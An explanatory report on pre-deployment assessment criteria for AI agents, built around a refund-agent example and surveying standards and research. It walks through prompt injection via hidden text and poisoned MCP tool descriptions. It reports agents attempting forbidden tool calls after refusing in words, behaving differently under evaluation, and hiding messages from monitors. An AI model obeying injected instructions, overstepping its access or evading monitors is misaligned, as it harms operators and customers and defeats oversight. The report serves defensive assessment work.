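# Criteria for assessing the security, resilience and accountability of AI agents before deployment

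## What an AI agent is and who is writing criteria for it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it do more than produce text, such as look up a record, send an email or move money. Companies and governments now give agents work that employees used to do. Before an agent starts, somebody has to judge whether it resists attack, whether it fails safely and whether anyone will answer for what it does. Standards bodies, security agencies and private certifiers were all writing criteria for that judgement in 2026, but they have made less progress than you would expect from the number of documents.

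### One refund, step by step

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the £38 back. The message goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model (American agencies call it scaffolding). The harness combines the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and anything in the agent's memory from earlier conversations with this customer into one text. It passes that text to the model, the trained network that produces text and decisions.

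The model can reach the order database only by writing a request, in an agreed format, for a tool to look up the order. The harness reads the request, checks that the lookup tool is on the permitted list, and runs it with a credential, which is a secret key that the database accepts as proof of the right to read orders. The harness adds the result to the text, and the model takes another turn, in which it requests the payment tool and supplies an order number and an amount.

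The harness then applies the shop's rule that refunds of up to £50 per order go through automatically and larger ones wait for an employee. Since £38 is within the limit, the harness calls the payment company with a second credential, records in memory that the order has been refunded, and calls the model one last time to write a polite reply.

The model made the decisions here but could not carry them out itself. The credentials gave the agent its power to act, within limits set by the harness. If the shop swapped the payment key for one that could also change customers' bank details, the agent would become much more dangerous without any change to the model. An assessment should therefore cover the deployment, meaning one agent as one organisation has configured it, with its model version, harness, tools, credentials, environment and owner.

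### Security, resilience and accountability

Security is the ability to keep to authorised behaviour and protect data when someone attacks or misuses the agent. One form of attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads to turn it from its task. Suppose the customer attaches a delivery note with a line in white type on a white background, saying that the shop now owes a goodwill payment of £49 on each of the customer's last ten orders. The model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's attachment as parts of the same text, and may fail to keep them apart. If it fails, the agent requests ten payments, each under the limit, and the shop loses £490.

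Resilience is the ability to keep working, stop safely or recover when something goes wrong, and it can fail without an attack. The payment company accepts the £38 refund, but its confirmation gets lost. The model receives an error and tries again, so the customer receives £76. A resilient agent would check whether the first payment had gone through. If it could not find out, it would enter a safe state, a defined condition such as "order frozen, employee notified".

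Accountability means that someone can trace each action to an authority and to a named party who must answer for it. At the end of the month, the shop's accountant finds a £900 refund. The log shows only that the agent's key authorised it, with no record of a customer request, the version of the instructions in use or an employee's approval. The shop blames the vendor, and the vendor points out that the shop set the limits. Nobody can now establish whether the refund was correct.

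An agent can have one of these properties and lack the others. A shop might have an immaculate record of all ten fraudulent payments.

### What a criterion has to contain

No agent could clearly fail the requirement "The agent must handle refunds securely". A criterion like those in standards also specifies how to check the requirement, what evidence the check must produce, and what counts as passing. A criterion for the shop's £50 rule might look like this:

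| Part | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The agent pays out no more than £50 on any one order unless a named employee has approved the refund. |
| Method of checking | An assessor sends requests above the limit. Some falsely claim that a manager has agreed; others split the sum into several small claims. |
| Evidence | The requests, the payment company's own records, the approval records, and the versions of model, harness and instructions under test. |
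| Pass condition | Every order with more than £50 refunded has a matching earlier approval. One without it fails the criterion. |

The assessor reads the payment company's records because the agent's own account of what it did may be wrong. Even so, the ten injected payments of £49 would meet the criterion, since each belongs to a different order. A deployment can meet a fully checkable criterion and still lose money to an attack that the criterion's writer did not think of, which is one reason criteria come in sets.

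A standard is a published set of requirements that a recognised body has agreed, usually by consensus among firms, officials and experts. Ideally, it is worded precisely enough that two competent assessors would reach the same verdict. Standards are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. Guidance is advice, and an organisation can choose which parts to follow. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It produces a number, such as the share of simulated refund requests an agent handled correctly, but doesn't set a passing score. A law is binding whether or not the people it covers agreed to it, but legislators tend to use general words such as "appropriate" and leave standards bodies to work out what those mean in practice.

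These distinctions are less clear in practice. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises clients that the frameworks of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are not binding regulation but often influence procurement standards and supervisors' expectations, especially in finance. A shop may well first encounter a voluntary guideline as a clause in its bank's supplier contract.

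### NIST, and how "AI" became "SI"

NIST began by requesting information on the security of AI agent systems in a January notice (Federal Register, 2026). The notice listed measures already in use, including least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs. The request drew over 80 substantive comments, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026).

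While that request was open, NIST launched its programme on agents on 17 February 2026 with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The Initiative has three pillars: agent standards led by industry, open-source protocols through which agents connect to other systems, and research into agent security and identity. According to the programme's page, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the standards work is meant to produce "voluntary guidelines" to inform what industry then writes, so NIST did not set out to write a pass-or-fail standard for agents itself.

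The unit in charge was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It had been the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under the new name, according to a NIST news list. Documents from October 2026 onwards call it CAISSI. The centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives no date or reason for the later change and still lists an assessment of a Chinese model under the old initials.

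The centre probably changed its name because of an executive order. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that on 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order directing federal departments and agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "superintelligence" and "SI". The next day, NIST made its last edit to *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page nine years older than the order. The link between the order and the centre's new name is inferred from these dates, but it is hard to think of another explanation.

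An assessor will see both "AI" and "SI" in contracts and can treat them as the same term. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines an "SI agent" as any system that interacts with an environment and autonomously takes actions towards a specified goal, and that typically consists of a generative model plus scaffolding that gives it tools. The shop's refund agent meets this definition. The system does not have to exceed human abilities, although "superintelligence" ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect that does, as Giella notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The order also leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, and Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

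Most of NIST's later work on agents uses the new vocabulary. The *Key Practices*, which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), are ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the three agencies say deployers may use them too.

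Their central term is the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. The double payment for the kettle might count if it were serious enough. The ten injected payments would not, because the definition treats an agent that obeys a hidden instruction as directed. A shop that adopted only the practices would have a plan for agents that go wrong on their own, but would still need one for fraud.

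Three shorter or more preliminary pieces followed in the autumn:

- Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, wrote the second entry in a NIST blog series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission to act.
- A workshop of more than 400 participants in May led to the report announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which names an update of the agency's general guidelines on incident response as future work.
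- Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft with four co-authors that is open for comment until 18 December, classifies attacks and defences and fixes a vocabulary for them. It continues a series formerly numbered NIST AI 100-2, and a bulletin from NIST (2026) describes its focus as attacks on agentic systems.

An assessor could not use any of these to pass or fail the refund agent. The draft taxonomy provides terms that others can use to write criteria. The *Key Practices* are closer to criteria, but they only state requirements. One is to build mechanisms that "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity" after an incident or a near miss. To turn that into a criterion, somebody has to decide how many seconds count as "rapidly" and how to test the mechanisms in a drill.

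### The May 2026 guidance and its five groups of risk

The fullest official treatment so far is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published in May 2026. It describes an agent as above, with a model, tools, outside data and memory, and adds planning workflows and the ability of some agents to create sub-agents. It groups the risks into five categories.

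**Privilege risks** arise when an agent has access it does not need. In the agencies' example, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and the organisation reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access and can approve payments. The audit log looks normal because every action is recorded under a trusted name.

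**Design and configuration risks** come from choices made in setting up the system. In one example, an organisation gives a third-party scheduling component broad access to an agent that sorts support tickets. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on permission checks it made at start-up. Because the organisation has not isolated its agents from one another, the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. This could happen even if the refund agent had passed every test of its own conduct.

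**Behaviour risks** arise when agents act in ways their designers did not intend. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies also include deception and prompt injection in this category, and they warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, which would make test results less reliable.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. For example, a small coordination flaw can lead several agents to keep replanning and handing tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. One agent may then invent an output that the next accepts as fact.

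**Accountability risks** arise when nobody can reconstruct a decision. For example, planning, retrieval and execution agents might together approve an incorrect payment. Because each agent handled only part of the task and the logs are fragmented, the organisation cannot tell which component or design choice was at fault.

The risks are grouped more by their cause than by the property that is lost, so the groups overlap. An over-broad credential, for example, belongs under both privilege and configuration. Resilience has no group of its own, and its failures are spread across the behaviour and structural risks. Resilience appears as a heading only among the remedies, above advice on fail-safe defaults, containment and rolling the agent back to a version known to work.

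The agencies arrange those remedies by stage, from design through development and deployment to operation, and indicate whether each stage most concerns developers, vendors or operators. They refer readers to outside lists, such as those of OWASP and MITRE, for particular attacks. They want organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber security frameworks, and an appendix sets out what organisations should have in place before they introduce any agent.

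The agencies' most restrictive advice, given in the introduction, is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Read strictly, this might rule out the refund agent, which handles payments and customers' personal data. The shop would have to argue that a refund capped at £50 is low-risk, but the advice gives no test for what counts as low-risk. The agencies cite the immaturity of relevant standards as one reason agents are harder to secure.

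### Australia's addendum, Singapore's framework and the EU's Article 15

The Australian Government uses firmer wording in the agentic addendum to its AI technical standard. The section on evaluation opens with "Agencies must" and lists four criteria. Government agencies have to test agents for robustness against unexpected inputs and evaluate how each agent works with its tools, its environment and its memory. For the refund agent, the tools criterion would mean checking that it picks the payment tool when it should and passes on the correct amount. The memory criterion would mean checking that it accurately recalls an earlier refund.

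This is the official text closest in form to a standard for agents, because it sets requirements and suggests methods, such as comparing an agent's results with a prepared set of correct answers. But the four criteria have no pass condition. An agency that measured its agent's success rate at 70 per cent would have met the requirement to measure it, but would still have to decide alone whether 70 per cent was enough.

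Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The voluntary framework has four strands: assess and limit risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and equip end users to act responsibly. Like the May guidance, it emphasizes restricting an agent's access before the agent starts work. Private bodies are also writing criteria, including those in the certification scheme AIUC-1 and in a proposal called the Agent Reliability Profile.

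Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers can achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, and their security measures must address, where appropriate, attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not mention agents, and it applies to an agent only if the Act classes it as high-risk, as it does with many systems that screen job applicants or score people's credit. It most likely would not cover an agent that handles refunds.

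The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Under the original timetable the duties already apply to the listed uses, so a supplier should check the consolidated text of the Act before planning around the later dates.

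## What a test of the model leaves out

Before a shop assesses its refund agent, other people have usually tested the model inside it. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and outside groups publish more. Most of these tests give the model a question or a request and grade its reply. They measure what the model knows, how accurately it completes set tasks, whether it declines harmful requests, and whether it still declines when a user tries to trick it into complying (a jailbreak). Each of these measurements leaves a related question about the agent unanswered.

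| What the test measures | Question about the model | Question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Can it state the shop's refund rules? | Does it apply them before requesting a payment, when nobody has mentioned them? |
| Task accuracy | Does it work out the correct refund in a written exercise? | Does the right customer receive the right sum, once, even if the payment company's confirmation goes missing? |
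| Refusal | Does it decline, in words, to help with fraud? | Does it also leave the payment tool alone? |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Can a user talk it into producing forbidden text? | Can a stranger's attachment cause a payment that looks routine in the accounts? |

### Knowledge, accuracy, refusal and jailbreaks

A model that can answer questions about a security flaw may still fail to avoid it when working as an agent. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, asked coding agents to install the software required by a project whose files called for versions with published security flaws. They tested nine combinations of model and harness, 30 times each, and the agents installed the flawed version in all 270 runs. The models could describe the same flaws when asked about them directly. In a separate trial with one model and one package, an instruction to check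 versions against known flaws raised refusals from 2 in 10 to 10 in 10.

A test of task accuracy ends with an answer, which a person using a chatbot would read before acting on it. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a reply to NIST's request for information, observes that chatbots get human oversight by default because people have to read each output to get any value from it. But nobody reads the refund agent's request before the harness pays out £38. The written test also involves no payment company, so it cannot show whether the agent would pay twice after an error, and an average score does not show how much the results vary between runs.

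A model can refuse a request in words and still attempt the forbidden action. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models mock tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and sent them requests for data they were supposed to protect. They recorded both the models' final replies and their tool calls. When the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever runs the model) encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times, but in 211 of those cases (79%) it also attempted the forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 7%. Even with safety reminders in the system prompt, there were 219 such cases across the six models. Some of these may have been exploratory lookups made before the model settled on refusing, but the data would still have left the database.

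In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in five smaller open models. They wrote matched versions of each harmful request, one for plain chat and others for a model with tools. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary tool-use prompting. Only the tool-use versions named particular tools, so the wording may account for part of the difference. An assessor therefore cannot take a written refusal as proof that the agent withheld the call, as *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also points out.

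Jailbreak tests assume a hostile user who wants something the model has learned to refuse. The person attacking the refund agent wants £49, and the agent pays out sums like that all day. The model has no reason to refuse the request itself, and can go wrong only by mistaking whose instruction it is. The attacker may also be someone other than the user, and a test that varies only what the user types would miss such an attack. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, through which a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user doing anything.

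### One model, several risks

Hayum and colleagues write, "Agent security risk is not an inherent property of the model." They list ten features of a deployment that shape its risk, including how many untrusted sources feed the agent, what it is allowed to change and whether anyone can undo its actions. They argue that an agent that can only read data poses a fundamentally different risk from one that can modify systems, even if an attacker compromises both in the same way.

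For the refund agent, a rough calculation brings this out. The expected monthly loss from hidden instructions is

*hostile messages per month × share that the agent obeys × loss from each success.*

The first term depends on the agent's surroundings, the second mainly on the model, and the third on access. Suppose that 30 messages a month carry hidden instructions and the model obeys one in ten. Each success brings the attacker ten payments of £49. (All these figures are invented.)

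| What the shop sets up | Hostile messages | Share obeyed | Loss per success | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only key | 30 | 10% | £0 | £0 |
| Payment key | 30 | 10% | £490 | £1,470 |
| Payment key that can also change bank details | 30 | 10% | £20,000 | £60,000 |
| Payment key, one automatic refund per customer each month | 30 | 10% | £49 | £147 |
| Payment key, more resistant model | 30 | 1% | £490 | £147 |
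| Payment key, messages from logged-in customers only | 3 | 10% | £490 | £147 |

The first three rows use the same model, so any test of the model would give them the same score. With the read-only key, the shop loses no money, although a hijacked agent might still put one customer's address into a reply to another. The last three rows give the same result because each cuts one term by a factor of ten. A shop cannot make a model ten times more resistant, but it can add a refund limit in an afternoon and check that the limit works.

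The formula treats the three terms as independent, which is not quite true. A shop known to pay out £490 will attract more hostile messages, and the harness affects how often the model obeys, as the experiments below show. Still, the calculation explains why *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), which proposes the Agent Reliability Profile, assesses a deployment rather than a product or a model release. It treats an agent in a test environment with read-only credentials as a different risk from the same product with live credentials.

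### Four layers and the evidence each needs

If the model is only one source of risk, an assessor needs a way to decide how to examine the others. Yang, Zheng and colleagues offered one for red teaming in *Securing the AI Agent*, a June 2026 report from a security laboratory at Tencent. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The researchers divide an agent into four layers and ask, for each, what is the weakest kind of evidence that would establish a flaw.

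The infrastructure layer consists of the servers and control panels that host the system. Signature evidence, meaning a match with a known external pattern, is enough for this layer. If a model server reports a version number that appears in a security advisory, the assessor has a finding without attacking anything. The AI-Infra-Guard software checks for such matches with 1,443 vulnerability rules covering 75 components.

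The protocol and capability layer covers the outside tools an agent can call and the add-on packages, known as skills, that extend it. For example, a payment tool might come with a description containing an instruction to copy every customer's details to a second address. A list of version numbers would not reveal this, so a person or a model has to read the description and the code and work out what they mean. Yang and colleagues call this semantic evidence.

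Flaws in the behaviour layer appear only when the deployed agent is running, so the assessor has to interact with it. One method is to ask the agent to summarise a document containing a hidden instruction to end the reply with a particular marker. If the marker appears, the agent obeyed the hidden instruction, and assessors don't have to debate how to interpret the reply.

The model layer concerns how well the model's refusals hold up under many kinds of attack. A single conversation is weak evidence of this, so assessors need to measure how often attacks succeed over a large number of attempts.

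Yang and colleagues derive a working rule from this: use the method that takes the fewest resources while still producing the evidence a layer requires. The rule also explains why more model testing cannot make up for gaps elsewhere, since even a million jailbreak attempts would not reveal that the shop's order database has no password.

In this scheme, "sufficient" means sufficient to show that a flaw exists, as one hijacked conversation does for the refund agent. This is a weakness for anyone who has to approve the agent, because a hundred failed attempts would not prove that it can't be hijacked. An assessor who wants to pass the agent therefore needs rates at the behaviour layer as well. The layers also cover only security, so a payment confirmation that gets lost by accident belongs to none of them.

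In the report's one experiment, Yang and colleagues ran their scanner for malicious skills with nine different models, keeping its audit instructions fixed. It caught between 94.9% and 99.7% of the harmful skills. False alarms varied much more, from 1.2% of harmless skills with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.7% with GPT 5.5. (The percentages fit a test set of about 556 skills, a tenth of the 5,520 cases in the full benchmark.) These results are useful to someone choosing a model for the scanner, but they do not test the scheme, because the experiment does not compare one kind of evidence with another at the same layer.

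*AgentTrap* (2026) comes closer to doing so, with 91 malicious and 50 harmless skills. Two rule-based scanners flagged 26 and 31 of the malicious ones. A language model that reviewed the files for meaning flagged 80, with fewer false alarms. This supports the claim that rules are too weak for the second layer. But two other scanners that combined rules with a language model flagged only 50 and 44, so using a language model does not guarantee a good result.

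### Changing the harness, then the model

Evaluators can directly test how much of an agent's security comes from the model and how much from the harness by holding one fixed and changing the other.

Bagmar and Saraf tested the same model in different harnesses. They prepared a software project whose setup instructions sent the agent to an untrusted package server on the same machine. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the problem before installing anything in 10 out of 10 runs in Anthropic's Claude Code, and in 9 out of 30 runs with identical files in GitHub's Copilot CLI.

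A second comparison favored Copilot CLI. When the untrusted server was on the public internet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed it in all 10 runs in Claude Code and caught it in all 10 in Copilot CLI. Neither harness was safer in both comparisons. Bagmar and Saraf credit Claude Code's better result in the first comparison to its pause for approval before it runs a command, and Copilot's in the second to security guidance in its system prompt. Both explanations are plausible, but each comparison changed the whole harness, so neither can isolate the feature responsible.

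The system prompt alone can greatly change an agent's behavior. In the experiment by Cartagena and Teixeira, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden tool calls in 16% of cases when the prompt encouraged tool use, 31% when it was neutral, and 73% when it added safety reminders. A shop that rewrote its instructions to make the agent more helpful could invalidate much of what a model test had found.

Added defences also affect how often attacks succeed. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that attacks on an older model, GPT-4o mini, succeeded in 45% of 40 generated cases without a defence. A defence called CaMeL reduced this to 5%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 70% to 32.5%. Another, PromptArmor, reduced successful attacks to 12.5%, with task completion at 75%. With so few cases, the exact figures deserve little weight, but the drop from 45% is too large to put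 down to chance.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports the largest experiment on changing the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format through which agents find and call outside tools. Each tool comes with a description that goes straight into the text the model receives. Shaikh and Montaruli set up a malicious tool server alongside a legitimate one and hid instructions in what the malicious server supplied, mostly in its tool descriptions. The instructions were typically to send a secret file to an attacker. The researchers tried 45 versions of the attack on 18 models in 12 set-ups, of which 11 used frameworks (software libraries from which developers build harnesses) and one used a direct connection without a framework.

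Attack success, averaged over the same set-ups, ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. The frameworks differed far less. Nine of the 12 set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, averaged over all the models. These figures count any attempt to carry out the attacker's instruction, and Shaikh and Montaruli verified theft of the secret in only 12% of the successes.

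This seems to contradict Bagmar and Saraf, but the likely explanation is that none of the 12 set-ups had a deliberate defence against this attack, so switching between them neither added nor removed one. Claude Code and Copilot CLI, by contrast, are finished products with their own safeguards. The averages also hide some variation among the nine similar set-ups. The attack's success rate against a single model varied by a median of 10 percentage points across them, and by 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick. AG2, a framework outside this group, had a rate of only 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating that accident as protection.

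Bagmar and Saraf also compared models within a single harness, Claude Code. With the untrusted server on the same machine, Opus 4.8 caught the attack 10 times out of 10, Sonnet 4.6 three times and Haiku 4.5 never. Whether an agent catches the attack depends heavily on both the model and the harness, and can't be predicted from either alone.

### The case for testing the model

Model tests are still worthwhile. The worst model's rate of 49.7% is more than a hundred times the best model's 0.4%. If those rates carried over to the refund agent with its payment key, which is a generous assumption because the attacks differ, the expected monthly loss would be about £59 with the best model and £7,300 with the worst. Few changes to a harness would save as much without making the agent less useful.

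A flaw in a model also affects every product built on it. A shop could replace its framework and find that the new one passes the same poisoned descriptions to the same susceptible model. The shop also can't rely on the framework's makers to fix the problem. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of it to four vendors, who rejected them all. Testing the model once and publishing the result helps thousands of organisations that could never run the test themselves.

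In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) test models in a way that tells you more about agents than a jailbreak score does. At each call, a model has only the text that the harness supplies, so they can freeze an imaginary agent at one moment, insert an attack into that text, and score what the model does next, without building the rest of the agent. They call this a threat snapshot.

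The benchmark has ten imaginary agents, each at three levels of defence, which makes 30 snapshots. The attacks came from an online game in which 947 people tried to break the agents. The researchers kept the 210 strongest of 194,331 attempts. They tested 34 models, running 21 attacks on each snapshot five times, for a total of 3,150 scored responses per model. A model's vulnerability score is the average of these scores, from 0 for complete resistance to 1 for a completely successful attack.

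Larger models were not reliably more secure than smaller ones from the same family. More capable models tended to do better, but the two most capable ranked 8th and 14th. A shop therefore can't infer a model's resistance to attack from its size or general ability, and needs a direct test of that resistance. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first at every level of defence, which suggests that a good choice of model remains good after some changes to the harness. However, the defences were light, consisting of a stricter prompt or the same model checking its own output. Bazinska and colleagues say that the model's security is only one component of an agent's, and that their method cannot estimate how likely a poisoned document is to reach the model.

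The most serious argument for model testing concerns very capable models. Rules in a harness stop only the actions their author foresaw. When Cartagena and Teixeira switched on rules that blocked forbidden calls, leaks of personal data fell in all six models, by between 6 and 31 percentage points under a neutral prompt. But they detected no fall in how often the models attempted the calls. Preventing harm then depends on the rules having no gaps, and the ten payments of £49 showed one. Cartagena and Teixeira cite research in which sequences of individually harmless calls added up to a harmful result in over 90% of attacks. A more capable model would presumably find more such sequences.

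Monitoring may weaken in the same way. Hayum and colleagues cite an experiment in which models exchanged hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text while equally capable systems monitored them, and stronger models did this better. An organisation that relies entirely on outside controls risks the model improving faster than those controls.

Conversely, a model can rely on access controls to block requests it should not make. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified an attempt to manipulate it and decided not to help. It then requested four secret credentials anyway, reasoning that the access controls would determine whether the user had permission. The controls were on and blocked the request. If the shop's engineers had left them off because of the model's good refusal score, nothing would have stopped it.

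### What model evidence can contribute

Model test results are most useful early on, for ruling models out. If a model obeys hidden instructions in 40% of trials, the shop can reject it, or give it only a read-only key, before spending anything on a full assessment. Even if the rate were 0.4%, the shop would still need the refund limits, because an attacker who could make 500 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

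The shop can also use a published rate as the middle term of the refund calculation if the test resembles the deployment. It should check that the testers used the same model version and recorded tool calls as well as text. It should also check whether the provider was filtering requests at the time, since Shaikh and Montaruli excluded cases in which a provider's filter stopped Claude Fable 5 from answering. Counting those cases as successful attacks would raise Claude Fable 5's rate from 0.4% to as much as 13.5%.

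An assessment should also measure how much useful work the model did, since a refund agent that never calls the payment tool is safe but useless to the shop. In Cartagena and Teixeira's neutral condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls 80% of the time, against 21% to 33% for the other five models, but largely because it often called no tools. When the models did call tools, each of the six avoided the forbidden ones only 11% to 24% of the time.

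Hsu and colleagues would accept a vendor's assessment as evidence about a deployment, but the verdict would still apply to the deployment itself. The shop would therefore run a sample of the attacks from the model test against its own agent, with its own instructions, tools and limits, in a copy of its systems where no real money can move. If the bare model requests the fraudulent payment in 10% of trials and the full agent completes it in 1%, the harness is stopping nine in ten of the fraudulent payments the model requests. If both figures are 10%, the harness is adding no protection against those attacks, and the shop knows the harness needs fixing.

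## Describing the agent and its permitted limits

MLCommons (2025), a non-profit consortium known for its AI benchmarks, asked its community what evaluations they would need to decide whether to launch an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. A shop deciding whether to launch such an agent can't choose its tests until it has written down which agent it is testing and what it claims about that agent.

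### A claim that could turn out to be false

The claim "our refund agent is safe" and the requirement to handle refunds "securely" are both too vague to test clearly. MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to the international body that coordinates financial regulators, argues for claims that name the operating context, the permitted and prohibited actions, and the controls. The shop's rule that refunds above £50 need approval can serve as such a claim, because a single unapproved refund of £51 would disprove it.

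The claim also needs to refer to a fixed version of the agent. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to see which still work for agents. It divides assurance into claims, evidence, and an argument for why a test result should hold in use, and concludes that agents mainly weaken the argument. If the shop tests its agent in November and gives it a tool for issuing vouchers in December, the November results are still accurate for the version tested, but customers are now dealing with a different one.

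Memory can change an agent even when nobody changes its settings. The refund agent might note after three conversations that a customer is trustworthy, and by January it might be checking her claims less carefully, though every version number would be the same as in November. Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem in an imagined naval system that tracks shipping from one watch to the next. It passes on its inferences mixed with its observations, and the officer taking over can't tell them apart. Freezing the memory would keep the tested system fixed, but it would also remove the ability the navy wanted. These cases are illustrations, and the researchers ran no experiments to measure how much such changes matter.

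Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods cannot support broad claims about how a whole agent system behaves. They argue that the methods could support narrower claims if they mature. The shop therefore has good reason to claim less and to specify exactly what it is claiming.

### What identifies a deployment

The Agent Reliability Profile is the most detailed proposal for writing such a claim. Hsu and colleagues, several of whom work with MLCommons, circulated it in September 2026 as a working draft for financial services. It begins by listing the information that identifies a deployment. The details for the refund agent below are invented.

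| Part of the identity | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The vendor's model, version 4.1 |
| Harness and its policy settings | Harness 2.3, with the refund rules and standing instructions of 1 December |
| Tool catalogue | Order lookup, payments, replies to customers, memory |
| Credentials and roles | Keys that can read orders, make refunds and send replies |
| Operating environment | The shop's cloud account, with the model on the vendor's servers |
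| Accountable owner | The head of customer service, by name |
| Time in force | From 9 a.m. on 7 December 2026 |

If any tools come through MCP servers, the catalogue has to include everything those servers offer. A multi-agent system also needs a record of which agents can communicate with each other, what each may delegate, and how credentials pass between them.

The list omits the contents of the agent's memory, so two agents with identical entries could treat the same customer differently. The shop should add those contents, for example by saving a copy of the memory at the start of the test.

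Some organisations would struggle to fill in the table because their older systems make it hard to tell which tools an agent can access. Hsu and colleagues say that such deployments deserve close scrutiny whatever their owners claim, and they invite comments on whether the Profile should accommodate them.

### Five tiers of autonomy

A Profile's central claim is that the agent "functions reliably within its operating boundary". This boundary has four parts, which the draft calls axes: an autonomy tier, an operational design domain, a set of action classes and a control envelope.

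The autonomy tier describes how much the agent does without a person, and who takes over when it cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | Nobody needs to | Shows an employee the refund rules |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each at a person's request | The person | Drafts one reply |
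| T2 | Carries out several steps, but a person approves every material action | The person | Prepares refunds for an employee to approve |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or at set triggers | The person, after a handover | Pays small refunds and passes larger ones to an employee |
| T4 | Acts without approval, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, by entering a tested safe state | Pays small refunds and freezes every other request |

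If nobody has specified an agent's limits or fallback for a deployment, that deployment gets the status U (unprofiled). Its owner must then fix the gap, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

The refund agent probably belongs in T3, because the draft's closest example is a T3 trade-surveillance agent that closes low-scoring alerts itself and escalates certain others. One could also argue for T4, since no employee sees a £38 refund before it goes out. Two careful assessors could still disagree, and Hsu and colleagues list the consistency of such judgements as an open research question. The tier also depends on how employees behave, since an agent set up as T2 counts as T3 if they approve its proposals by reflex.

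A higher tier is not always more dangerous. An agent in T4 with a well-tested safe state may be safer than one in T3 that hands over to an employee who never answers. The draft therefore records six further facts beside the tier:

- how sensitive the agent's data is
- whether anyone can reverse its actions
- how much it affects customers and markets
- whether its tools are fixed in advance
- who stands behind its components
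- how many people it affects

### A domain borrowed from automated driving

An operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed an automated driving system. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists example restrictions on geography, time of day and road characteristics, so a car's domain might be motorways in daylight. According to guidance from the University of York, a vehicle with a declared domain must operate safely inside it, detect when the conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control back to the driver.

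An agent's domain covers the use case, the data, the scope of the work, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. The refund agent's domain might be refunds to UK consumers on card orders from the last 90 days. If a trade customer claims for 400 broken kettles, the agent should recognise that the request is outside its domain and stop or pass it on.

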